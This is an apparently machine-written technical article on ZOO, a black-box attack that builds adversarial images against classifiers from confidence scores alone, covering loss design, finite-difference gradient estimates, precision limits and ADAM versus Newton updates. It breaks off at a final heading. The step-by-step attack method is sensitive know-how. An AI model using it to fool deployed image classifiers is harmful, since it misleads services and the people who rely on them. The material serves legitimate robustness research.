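# Zeroth-order optimisation attacks on neural networks (ZOO-ADAM and ZOO-Newton) and gradient masking as a defence

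## Adversarial examples and attackers who see only a model's outputs

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is a method for making an image classifier give wrong answers without any knowledge of its internals. The attacker submits images, reads the confidence scores the model returns, and uses them to create an adversarial example, which is an image deliberately and slightly altered so that the model mislabels it while a person notices little or no change. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presented two versions of the attack, ZOO-ADAM and ZOO-Newton. Both the attack and attempts to defend against it involve gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes. Gradient masking, a property of some models that makes their gradients useless to an attacker, is often listed as a defence against ZOO.

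### From pixels to confidence scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a confidence score for each class. The input numbers are usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. A colour photograph prepared for Inception-v3, a large network, has 299 × 299 × 3, or 268,203. The confidence scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

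The network does not produce these scores directly. It first computes a raw number for each class, the logit, which may be negative or as large as it likes. The softmax function then turns the logits Z₁, …, Z_K into scores:

F_k = exp(Z_k) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same scores, because the scores depend only on the differences between logits. With logits of 20, 10 and 0, cat scores almost 1 and dog only about 0.00005. A confident network has large differences like these, so its losing classes all score very close to zero.

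### Adversarial examples and their size

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) was the first paper to report adversarial examples in deep networks. It tentatively suggested that a network can do well on new images and still fail on near-copies of them because the inputs that cause failures are extremely improbable but dense, rather like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to virtually every test image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead attributed the failures to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs.

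Some arithmetic shows why linearity would be enough. Suppose the dog logit has a slope of 0.1, up or down, for each of 784 pixels. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the logit, it rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.9, which overturns the cat's lead of 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the logit by about 0.14, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from knowing which way to shift each pixel.

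An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder, especially when the model has a thousand labels.

The size of an alteration to an image can be measured by the L2 or L∞ distance between the original and the altered version. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The two can rank alterations differently. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an L∞ distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of 1.4, whereas flipping one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and use them because they are widely used. Some attacks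 work within a perturbation budget, a fixed maximum distance, while others, including ZOO, look for the smallest change that succeeds.

### What an attacker with full access can compute

The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input is a list of slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which a chosen quantity, such as the dog logit, changes as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker can use these slopes to decide how to change each pixel.

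An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the slope for every input value with little computation. A network is a chain of layers, so by the chain rule the slope at the input is a product of the layers' slopes. Backpropagation evaluates that product from the output backwards, reusing intermediate results from the forward pass, so one backward pass gives all 268,203 slopes for an Inception-v3 image. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the same small amount in a direction set by the sign of its slope. Mahmood and Rathbun's survey *Back in Black* (2021) describes the attack as requiring one forward and one backward pass.

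The attack that ZOO imitates is slower and more exact. Carlini and Wagner start from the problem an attacker would really like to solve, which is to find the nearest valid image that the model assigns to target class t. Standard optimisers cannot handle the condition "the model outputs t" directly, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty. In the L2 version, for an original image x₀, the attacker minimises

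‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x, t), where f(x, t) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x) − Z_t(x), −κ )

over images x whose pixels stay between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second is a margin loss, the gap between the strongest rival's logit and the target's. For the cat above, with dog as the target, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. It falls as the dog logit catches up, and with κ = 0 it stops at zero once the two are level. From there on only the distance term is left to reduce, and the optimiser pulls the image back towards the original as far as it can without losing the label. A positive κ demands a lead of that size, which helps when the image must also fool some other model.

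The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. In Carlini and Wagner's trials on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the higher values changed the image more than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest c that worked, which they found by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When comparing penalties, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which took up to 200,000 gradients for one image. This is practical when each gradient requires only one backward pass.

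They tried seven penalties and found that using logits rather than scores made a large difference. With randomly chosen targets and the same method of keeping pixels in range, attacks using the margin between logits always succeeded, while those using the same margin between softmax scores succeeded 44% of the time. Their analysis of a related penalty suggests why. As an image is changed into its adversarial version, the target's logit rises roughly linearly, so its score follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep later. No single value of c suits both parts of the curve, which is a problem for attackers who see only scores.

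### Kinds of access

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can backpropagate through it. A black-box attacker can at most query the model, submitting one input and reading one output each time. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box attacks by the access they assume. The model may return scores for every class, scores for the top few classes, or only the predicted label. The attacker may also be unable to query the model at all, as when malware has to get past a filter its author cannot test against.

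The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks in a similar way. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box evasion into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, which use only its labels. It lists zeroth-order optimisation as a popular score-based method, alongside evolution strategies and random walks. It covers transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on one model and use them against another, under a separate heading.

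*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which argued for label-only methods, held that real applications rarely expose a model's scores, whereas Chen and colleagues had in mind apps and software that do. According to Suya and colleagues, most commercial services return scores for a handful of likely classes. Google has little reason to report scores for all of the tens of thousands of labels that its Cloud Vision service uses, and Clarifai, another image-recognition service, returns at most 200. A partial list is enough for an untargeted attacker, but a targeted attacker whose chosen class is missing from it has no score to increase. ZOO's assumption that the attacker sees every score is therefore generous. It is most plausible where there are few classes, or where the attacker runs a sealed copy of the model on their own hardware.

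### Substitute models and the loss in transfer

Before ZOO, the main way to attack a model one could only query was to build an imitation and attack that. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did it with labels alone. (The NIST taxonomy describes their queries as score-based, which is a slip.)

The attacker collects a small set of representative images, has the target label them, and trains a substitute network on the result. Random noise was not useful for training the substitute, so Papernot and colleagues used the substitute's own gradient to create new images. For each image, they computed how the substitute's output for the assigned label varies with the pixels, then moved every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign. The new images probe regions where the output is changing, which is where class boundaries are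 likely to run. The target labels these images, the training set doubles, and the cycle repeats. Six rounds turn 100 starting images into 6,400. The attacker then runs any white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

The resulting images fooled a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind 84.24% of the time, even though the substitute classified only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly. That substitute started from 150 MNIST test images. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and its images fooled the classifier 78.72% of the time, so the attack does not need a share of the target's training data, as Mahmood and Rathbun's account of it implies. Simpler substitutes achieved rates of 96.19% against a model on Amazon's service and 88.94% against one on Google's.

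Those numbers are good for an attacker who sees only labels, but they are for untargeted attacks with quite visible changes (up to 0.3 per pixel against MetaMind), and the attack is less effective on the target than on the substitute. On a set of traffic signs, over 98.98% of the altered images fooled the substitute, and between 64% and 69% fooled the target. Papernot and colleagues say that the substitute's architecture has limited impact, but their figures for nine architectures range from 43% to 76%.

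Targeted adversarial images can lose nearly all their effect when transferred to another network. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial images on each of five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The untargeted images fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. The targeted images produced the chosen label every time on the network they were made on, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the others. Attacking four networks at once raised the targeted success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, but required larger changes to the pictures.

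Their geometric measurements help to explain the contrast. The boundary around the correct class lay in nearly the same place in all five networks, so a perturbation that crosses it in one tends to cross it in the others. However, the networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other, and the wrong classes beyond the boundary differed between networks. Papernot and colleagues had found that the gradients of substitute and target were correlated, but their substitutes were trained on the target's outputs, and the images were much smaller. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies gradient alignment between substitute and target as one of three factors that determine how well an attack transfers. The others are the target's own vulnerability and the stability of the substitute's loss, since an irregular loss leads the optimiser into local optima that exist only in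 the substitute.

### ZOO

Chen and colleagues attack the target model directly, without a substitute, so no effectiveness is lost in transferring examples between models. ZOO keeps Carlini and Wagner's minimisation, including the distance term and the constant c, but replaces the two parts that a black-box attacker can't obtain. It uses a loss computed from the confidence scores instead of the margin between logits. It also replaces backpropagation with an estimate of the slope, made by nudging one pixel value slightly up and slightly down, querying the model both times, and comparing the resulting losses. The method is called "zeroth-order" because the optimiser uses only values of the function, never its derivatives. Estimating a full gradient for one Inception-v3 image would take 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries, whereas a white-box attacker needs a single backward pass, so ZOO updates a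 small batch of pixel values at a time.

On small images, ZOO-ADAM succeeded almost as often as a white-box attack and far more often than a transfer attack. Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The white-box attack succeeded every time, and ZOO-ADAM succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. When they ran the white-box attack on a substitute model and transferred the resulting images to the target, the success rates were 26.74% and 5.3%, even though the substitute had the target's own architecture, which a real attacker could not count on. On CIFAR-10, ZOO-ADAM's images were also about as close to the originals as the white-box ones, with an average L2 distance of 0.40 against 0.38, while the few transferred images that worked averaged 5.74.

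## How ZOO estimates slopes from confidence scores

Chen and colleagues build ZOO's loss from the logarithms of the confidence scores.

### The loss

For a target class t, the loss is

f(x, t) = max( max over i ≠ t of log F_i(x) − log F_t(x), −κ )

where F_i(x) is the score of class i and log is the natural logarithm. This is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with log F in place of the logit Z. In an untargeted attack the loss is instead the lead of the original label, t₀, over its closest rival:

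f(x) = max( log F_t₀(x) − max over i ≠ t₀ of log F_i(x), −κ )

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so κ sets how many times larger the target's score must be than the runner-up's before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, ZOO's usual setting, the loss stops falling once the two scores are equal. Chen and colleagues set κ = 20 for the images they made on a substitute model and transferred, which requires a ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

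The ZOO paper describes the logarithm as essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the score. Inception-v3 gave one test photograph 97.0% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano", the target class. Suppose a small change to the image doubles the piano's score. The gap between the raw scores, 0.97, shrinks by only 0.000006, but the gap between their logarithms falls from 12.0 to 11.3, which is much easier to detect.

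Chen and colleagues also note that the logarithm preserves the order of the scores, so the loss still reaches zero exactly where the label changes. That is true of many functions, including the square root. The logarithm has a stronger property, which follows from the softmax formula. Taking the logarithm of a score gives

log F_i = Z_i − log( exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z_K) )

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log-score is subtracted from another:

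log F_i − log F_t = Z_i − Z_t

In the cat and dog example, the scores 0.67 and 0.24 have logarithms of −0.41 and −1.41, which differ by 1, as do the logits 2 and 1. An attacker cannot recover the individual logits this way because each log-score differs from its logit by an unknown constant that varies from image to image, as *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) explains. But ZOO only needs the difference between the logits, so its loss is the same function of the image as the white-box attack's, with the same slopes. It also avoids the trouble Carlini and Wagner had with penalties based on raw scores.

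This holds only if the scores are reported with enough precision. If a probe raises the logarithm of the piano's score by 0.00001, the score itself rises by 0.00000000006, and a service that reports six decimal places will return the same number. A score reported as zero is a worse problem because its logarithm is minus infinity. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same identity and encounter this problem with networks trained to be extremely confident, where the loss starts out infinite. They add a small constant to every score, which keeps the loss finite, but the identity no longer holds for scores smaller than the constant.

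### Slopes and curvatures from nearby images

For coordinate i (one colour channel of one pixel), ZOO's two queries raise and lower the value by a probing step h, and the slope estimate is the symmetric difference

slope ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

where e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Chen and colleagues use h = 0.0001 throughout. If the loss is 0.99999 after the upward probe and 1.00001 after the downward one, the slope is −0.00002 / 0.0002 = −0.1, so brightening the pixel helps the attack.

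ZOO-Newton also needs the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. It gets this from the same two values and the loss at the unaltered image:

curvature ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e_i) ) / h²

The extra query for curvature is shared by all coordinates probed around the same image, so adding every curvature to a full Inception-v3 gradient raises the total only from 536,406 queries to 536,407. According to Chen and colleagues, one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. If each query took 20 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a full gradient would take about three hours. In practice, ZOO probes 128 coordinates per round and then updates them all, so each round needs 256 queries, or 257 with curvatures.

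A one-sided difference, which compares f(x + h·e_i) with f(x), would nearly halve the number of queries needed to estimate the slopes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts 120,001 queries for an image with 120,000 values, against 240,000 for the symmetric version. The symmetric version is more accurate because errors due to curvature cancel between its two sides. Apart from rounding, it is exact for any quadratic, including the squared-distance term in ZOO's objective. The attacker doesn't need queries for that term, since it depends only on two images the attacker already has.

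### Truncation and rounding

Both formulas are approximations, and a Taylor expansion gives the size of their errors. Writing f′, f″ and so on for successive derivatives along one coordinate,

f(x ± h) = f ± h f′ + (h²/2) f″ ± (h³/6) f‴ + (h⁴/24) f⁗ ± …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of f(x − h) from that of f(x + h) and dividing by 2h gives f′ + (h²/6) f‴ plus smaller terms. Adding the two expansions, subtracting 2f and dividing by h² gives f″ + (h²/12) f⁗ plus smaller terms. The terms after f′ and f″ are the truncation error, which falls by a factor of about 100 when h falls by a factor of 10.

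Rounding error, by contrast, grows as h shrinks. A computer stores the loss with a relative error of about ε, the machine precision, so the absolute error is around ε times the loss. Machine precision is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can hold. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks when ZOO appeared, ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives seven significant digits. Subtracting two nearly equal losses cancels the digits they share but not the error, and dividing by h, or by h² for the curvature, magnifies that error.

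Chen and colleagues mention limited numerical precision but give no figures for it. The table below applies the standard formulas to a loss of 12, the bagel's starting value. Its figures are rough calculations and ignore errors that build up inside the network.

| | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation error | (h²/6) f‴ | (h²/12) f⁗ |
| Rounding error, roughly | ε·f / h | ε·f / h² |
| Rounding error at h = 0.0001, 32-bit | 0.014 | 140 |
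| Scale of the best step, 32-bit | ε^(1/3) ≈ 0.005 | ε^(1/4) ≈ 0.02 |

At ZOO's step size, rounding adds more error to the slope estimate than truncation does. The two errors would be equal only if the third derivative were about 8 million. Computing the logarithms in a more precise format would not help much, because the network has already rounded the logits.

The last row gives the h that minimises the sum of the two errors. Mikulski and Uhl (2026) derive these scales in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. Each scale must still be multiplied by a factor that depends on the function. They also measured the slope formula's error on small networks with two or three inputs by comparing its results with exact derivatives. Plotted against h, the error formed the expected V, and the best steps in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic followed the predicted scale. In BF16, a 16-bit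 format popular in deep learning, the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the whole range of the inputs, and they concluded that the format was unusable for finite differences. An attacker would have similar difficulty estimating slopes from a target that runs in such a format.

By this estimate, ZOO's step is about 50 times too small for slopes and nearly 200 times too small for curvatures, subject to the unknown factor. In 64-bit arithmetic, the scales are about 0.000006 for slopes and 0.0001 for curvatures, so ZOO's step of h = 0.0001 would suit the curvature estimate well if the network computed at that precision. Noisy outputs also require larger steps. According to *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), the best step for a slope grows with the cube root of the noise.

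The Taylor analysis assumes a smooth function, but many classifiers are not smooth. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Chen and colleagues attacked consist of linear layers, ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values). The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the pixels, and the margin is too, because the softmax denominator cancels. Within one linear piece, the slope formula has no truncation error and the margin's true curvature is zero. On MNIST, where ZOO adjusts pixel values directly, the only true curvature in the objective is therefore 2, from the squared distance. Rounding error in the curvature estimate can be much larger than this, which affects ZOO-Newton's steps. If there is a kink between the two probes, the slope estimate is an average of the slopes on either side. The kink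 can also shift the curvature estimate by as much as the change in slope divided by h, so with h = 0.0001, a change in slope of only 0.01 can add 100.

### Why rough slopes are enough

Chen and colleagues argue that an attack doesn't need accurate slopes, and give the fast gradient sign method as an example, since it uses only their signs. The attack can work even if some signs are wrong. In the earlier example, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.05 in the right direction raised the dog logit by 3.9. If a third of the signs were wrong, the shift would still raise it by 1.3, enough to overturn the cat's lead of 1. Real slopes differ in size, and rounding is most likely to flip the signs of the smallest ones, which affect the logits least. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) builds a black-box attack on estimating signs alone.

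The size of the error relative to the slopes depends on the size of the image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 attack closes a gap of 10 between logits within an L2 distance of 0.40, ZOO-ADAM's average for targeted attacks. The loss must then fall by 25 per unit of distance. Spread over the image's 3,072 values, this gives a typical slope of at least 25/√3,072, or 0.45, compared with a rounding error of about 0.01. It is therefore unsurprising that ZOO nearly matches the white-box attack on small images.

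The margin is much smaller on Inception-v3. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 2.22 to reach the hardest class they tried on that network. Closing the bagel's gap of 12 within the same distance implies a typical slope of about 0.01 for each of the 268,203 values, which is no larger than the rounding error in the table. Many single-value estimates could therefore have the wrong sign. ZOO moves blocks of neighbouring pixels together on large images to use fewer queries, and this also helps with the rounding error because the pixels' slopes add up when they have the same sign.

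An attacker can also tolerate errors in the estimates because the model's output shows whether the attack has worked. A bad estimate may waste queries or enlarge the change to the image, but it cannot lead the attacker to mistake a failed image for a successful one. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), a successor to ZOO by some of the same researchers, estimates the gradient from a single random direction until the first success, even though the paper's upper bound on the expected squared error exceeds the squared length of the gradient. It then averages over more directions to bring the image closer to the original. AutoZOOM succeeds about as often as ZOO, so accuracy seems to matter more for refining an adversarial image than for finding one.

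An estimate of exactly zero doesn't help the attack, because it has no sign to follow. Raw scores would often produce a zero estimate. Carlini and Wagner found that the slope of one score-based penalty averaged 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, around the original image and 1/2 at the nearest adversarial example. Across a probe 0.0002 wide, a slope of one in a million changes the loss by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, hundreds of times less than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. Both queries would therefore give the same loss, leaving the attack with no initial direction.

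### Keeping pixels valid

An adversarial image is only useful if its pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compare three ways of ensuring this. Projection resets any value that has left the range after each update, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss lets the optimiser's variable leave the range but evaluates the model on the nearest valid value, so the slope is zero outside the range and the optimiser can get stuck there. The third method, which they adopted, replaces each value with

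x = (1 + tanh w) / 2

and optimises w, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x is always valid.

ZOO uses the tanh substitution on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues found that it converged faster, but not on MNIST, where it made the estimated slopes vanish. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to w is the slope with respect to x multiplied by 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.002 for a nearly black one with x = 0.001. Moving w by 0.0001 then moves the nearly black pixel by only 0.0000002. If the pixel slope is 0.2 and the loss is about 10, the losses at the two probes differ by less than a tenth of the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so the estimate is usually zero. This affects MNIST because most of its pixels are black or white, whereas most CIFAR-10 pixels are well inside the range. Backpropagation avoids the problem because it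 multiplies by 0.002 instead of subtracting two nearly equal losses.

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues therefore use projection. Its drawback seems minor here, because in Carlini and Wagner's trials with the logit margin and randomly chosen targets, projection and tanh both succeeded every time, with average L2 distances of 3.41 and 3.47 respectively. Projection can still distort slope estimates for pixels at the ends of the valid range. A black pixel is already at 0, for example, so the downward probe falls below the range. If the target's software clips that probe back to 0, the estimated slope has the right sign but half its true value.

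Ordinary image files also restrict ZOO, because they store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. One grey level is 1/255, about 0.0039, which is 39 times ZOO's probing step. If the attacker has to submit such files, both probes round to the same image and every slope is zero. ZOO as published therefore needs a model that accepts fractional pixel values. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, class ZOO as a grey-box attack because it directly uses the target system's own conversion of whole-number pixels to the network's scale, which a black-box attacker cannot access.

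Rounding can also undo a finished attack. When Bu and colleagues ran ZOO's code against Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 58%, but on only 6% after the altered images were rounded to whole grey levels. Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 100% to 10% in the same test. Their targeted attack on Inception-v3 changes an image by an average L2 distance of 0.96. Spread evenly, that would be 0.0019 per value, just under half a grey level, so rounding would erase it. Carlini and Wagner anticipated this problem and proposed a repair that adjusts one rounded value at a time, which they said never failed. The repair changes only the finished image, not the probes. For the probes, an attacker could set h to one grey level, which is close to the best 32-bit scale for slopes and would cut the bagel's rounding error from 0.014 to about 0.0004.

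## The two update rules: ZOO-ADAM and ZOO-Newton

An estimated slope shows which way to change a pixel value but not how far. ZOO-ADAM and ZOO-Newton use the same loss and probes, and differ only in how they calculate the change from the estimates.

### Changing a few values at a time

Both variants are forms of stochastic coordinate descent, which minimises a function of many variables by adjusting a few of them at a time. The basic version repeats three steps until the function stops falling:

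1. Pick a coordinate i at random.
2. Find the change δ that roughly minimises f(x + δ·e_i), with every other coordinate fixed.
3. Add δ to x_i.

Here f is the whole objective, the squared distance plus c times the margin loss. Chen and colleagues compare the approach to training a network on small random batches of examples, which uses an approximate gradient so that it can make many more updates. Coordinate descent can update a coordinate after estimating its slope with two queries, without estimating the full gradient.

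ZOO's batches of 128 coordinates use a graphics processor efficiently, but the calculation for each coordinate assumes that the other 127 stay fixed. This assumption introduces no error for the squared distance, which has a separate term for each pixel value, or for the margin as long as the image stays within one linear piece of a ReLU network. Moving 128 pixel values by 0.01 each shifts the image by an L2 distance of 0.11, which may take it into a neighbouring piece, but the next round of probes starts from the new image.

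### ZOO-ADAM

ADAM is an optimiser that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, and it is a common choice for training neural networks. It sets the size of each step from running averages of the slope and of the squared slope. ZOO-ADAM stores three numbers for every coordinate, all starting at zero: the average slope M, the average squared slope v, and a count T of the coordinate's updates so far. When a coordinate comes up and the probes give a slope g, the algorithm does the following:

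1. Increase the count: T ← T + 1.
2. Update the average slope: M ← β₁·M + (1 − β₁)·g, with β₁ = 0.9.
3. Update the average squared slope: v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g², with β₂ = 0.999.
4. Correct both averages for having started at zero: M̂ = M / (1 − β₁^T) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂^T).
5. Change the coordinate by δ = −η·M̂ / √(v̂ + ε), with step size η = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero.

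Without the correction in line 4, M would be only a tenth of the slope after one update, and v would be a thousandth of the slope squared. Each coordinate needs its own update count because random selection updates some coordinates more often than others. Ordinary ADAM needs only one count because it updates all coordinates at once.

Dividing by the root of the average squared slope makes the step almost independent of how steep the loss is. If a coordinate's slope keeps the same sign and size, the coordinate moves by about 0.01 at each update. If the sign keeps flipping, the slopes cancel in M but their squares still add up in v, so the steps shrink, which is useful when the estimates are noisy.

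The averages can also become out of date. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, each coordinate is updated about once every 24 rounds, or 42 times in 1,000 rounds. M mostly reflects the last ten or so updates, which span about 240 rounds, and the image may have changed a good deal in that time. The problem is worse on large images, where Chen and colleagues reset ADAM's memory partway through the attack.

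### ZOO-Newton

Newton's method treats the function along a coordinate as a parabola. If the slope is g and the curvature is q, the parabola's lowest point is a distance −g/q away. ZOO-Newton estimates both quantities from its probes and applies one of two rules:

- If q is positive, δ = −η·g/q.
- If q is zero or negative, δ = −η·g.

The second rule is needed because a parabola with negative curvature has a highest point instead of a lowest one, so dividing by q would move the coordinate towards that highest point, and because division is impossible when the curvature is zero. Chen and colleagues use η = 0.01 here too, so a Newton step covers only 1% of the distance to the estimated minimum. ZOO-Newton uses each estimate once and then discards it.

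### One coordinate by hand

Suppose the objective is 2.0001 at the current image, 2.0003 after the upward probe and 1.9999 after the downward one. With h = 0.0001,

slope = (2.0003 − 1.9999) / 0.0002 = 2

curvature = (2.0003 − 2 × 2.0001 + 1.9999) / 0.00000001 = 0

On this coordinate's first update, ADAM computes M = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and v = 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. The corrections turn these into M̂ = 2 and v̂ = 4, so the step is −0.01 × 2/2 = −0.01. The estimated curvature is zero, so ZOO-Newton uses its second rule and moves the coordinate by −0.01 × 2 = −0.02.

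If the slope had been 0.02, ADAM's first step would still have been −0.01, whereas ZOO-Newton's would have been −0.0002. ADAM's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of the slope, as in the fast gradient sign method.

The rules also differ if the next slope estimate for this coordinate is −2. ADAM's average slope becomes 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.02, or −0.105 after the correction, and the coordinate moves by only +0.0005. If the estimated curvature is again zero, ZOO-Newton moves the coordinate all the way back, by +0.02.

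### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues compared both variants with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and with two transfer attacks. The targeted attacks used 100 test images from each dataset and aimed each image at all nine wrong classes, for 900 attacks per dataset. The untargeted attacks used 200 images. The white-box attack and ZOO both searched for the constant c in up to nine runs, starting from 0.01, and ended a run early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations. Runs lasted at most 1,000 iterations, or 3,000 for ZOO on MNIST. Each ZOO iteration changes only 128 values, so a full run updates each MNIST pixel about 490 times and each CIFAR-10 value about 42 times, compared with 1,000 times in the white-box attack.

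For the transfer attacks, they trained a substitute model on 150 held-out test images, expanded through five rounds of Papernot and colleagues' augmentation. They then attacked the substitute with either Carlini and Wagner's attack or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM in the table), which shifted each pixel by 0.4.

| Data and attack | Untargeted success | L2 | Minutes | Targeted success | L2 | Minutes |
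|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| White-box | 100% | 1.481 | 0.48 | 100% | 2.007 | 0.53 |
| Substitute, FGSM | 40.6% | – | <0.01 | 7.48% | – | <0.01 |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 3.611 | 0.76 | 26.74% | 5.272 | 0.80 |
| ZOO-ADAM | 100% | 1.496 | 1.38 | 98.9% | 1.987 | 1.62 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 1.515 | 2.75 | 98.9% | 2.057 | 2.06 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
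| White-box | 100% | 0.180 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.380 | 0.16 |
| Substitute, FGSM | 76.1% | – | <0.01 | 11.48% | – | <0.01 |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 25.3% | 2.971 | 0.47 | 5.3% | 5.744 | 0.49 |
| ZOO-ADAM | 100% | 0.200 | 3.43 | 96.8% | 0.399 | 3.95 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 0.236 | 4.41 | 97.0% | 0.542 | 4.40 |

The times are averages per attack on a single graphics processor. They exclude training the substitute, which an attacker has to do only once. That training took 6.16 minutes for MNIST and 7.81 minutes for CIFAR-10. ZOO-ADAM was about three times slower than the white-box attack on MNIST and 17 to 25 times slower on CIFAR-10. Attacking a remote service would probably take much longer, since here the target ran on the researchers' own machine.

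The best transfer result, 76.1% on CIFAR-10, came from changes much larger than ZOO's. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.4 gives an L2 distance of about 22 before clipping, compared with ZOO-ADAM's average of 0.200. For targeted attacks on MNIST, ZOO-ADAM's average L2 distance is slightly smaller than the white-box attack's, but this may only be because the 1.1% of attacks that failed were hard ones and were excluded from the average.

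The two ZOO variants succeeded about equally often. Their targeted success rates on CIFAR-10 differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about two attacks in 900. But ZOO-Newton was slower in all four comparisons, and its images were further from the originals (36% further for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10). It makes only one more query per round than ZOO-ADAM, so it probably took longer because it needed more rounds before the loss stopped falling.

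### Why curvature helped so little

Chen and colleagues report that ADAM usually did better but don't explain why. One likely reason is that rounding can make ZOO-Newton switch almost at random between full gradient steps and much smaller ones. In the worked example, the objective is about 2, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If rounding raises the upper loss by that amount, the estimated slope changes only from 2 to about 2.001, but the estimated curvature rises from 0 to about 24, and ZOO-Newton's step shrinks from −0.02 to −0.0008. If rounding lowers the loss by the same amount, the curvature estimate is about −24, the second rule applies, and the step stays close to −0.02. ADAM's first step is −0.01 in every case.

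The margin has no curvature within a linear piece, so even exact curvature measurements would have given ZOO-Newton little information about these networks. On MNIST, where every pixel has the same curvature of 2, an exact Newton step would be −0.005 times the slope, which is gradient descent with a fixed step size. Chen and colleagues found that ADAM significantly outperformed ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the tanh substitution adds some curvature, but it comes from the attacker's choice of variable, not the network.

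The notes accompanying the researchers' code, IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, recommend ADAM with tuned parameters for most purposes but describe Newton as more stable close to the optimum. That is plausible, since Newton steps shrink with the slope and don't depend on averages of past gradient estimates. However, the final L2 distance partly depends on how well an attack behaves near the optimum, and ZOO-ADAM's was smaller in all four comparisons.

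Later software has followed the ADAM version. For example, Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* is described as ADAM coordinate descent. By default, it runs at most 20 iterations and updates one coordinate in each. On an image, that would change at most 20 values for each choice of c, so a failed attack with these settings would be poor evidence that a model is robust.

### ZO-AdaMM and random directions

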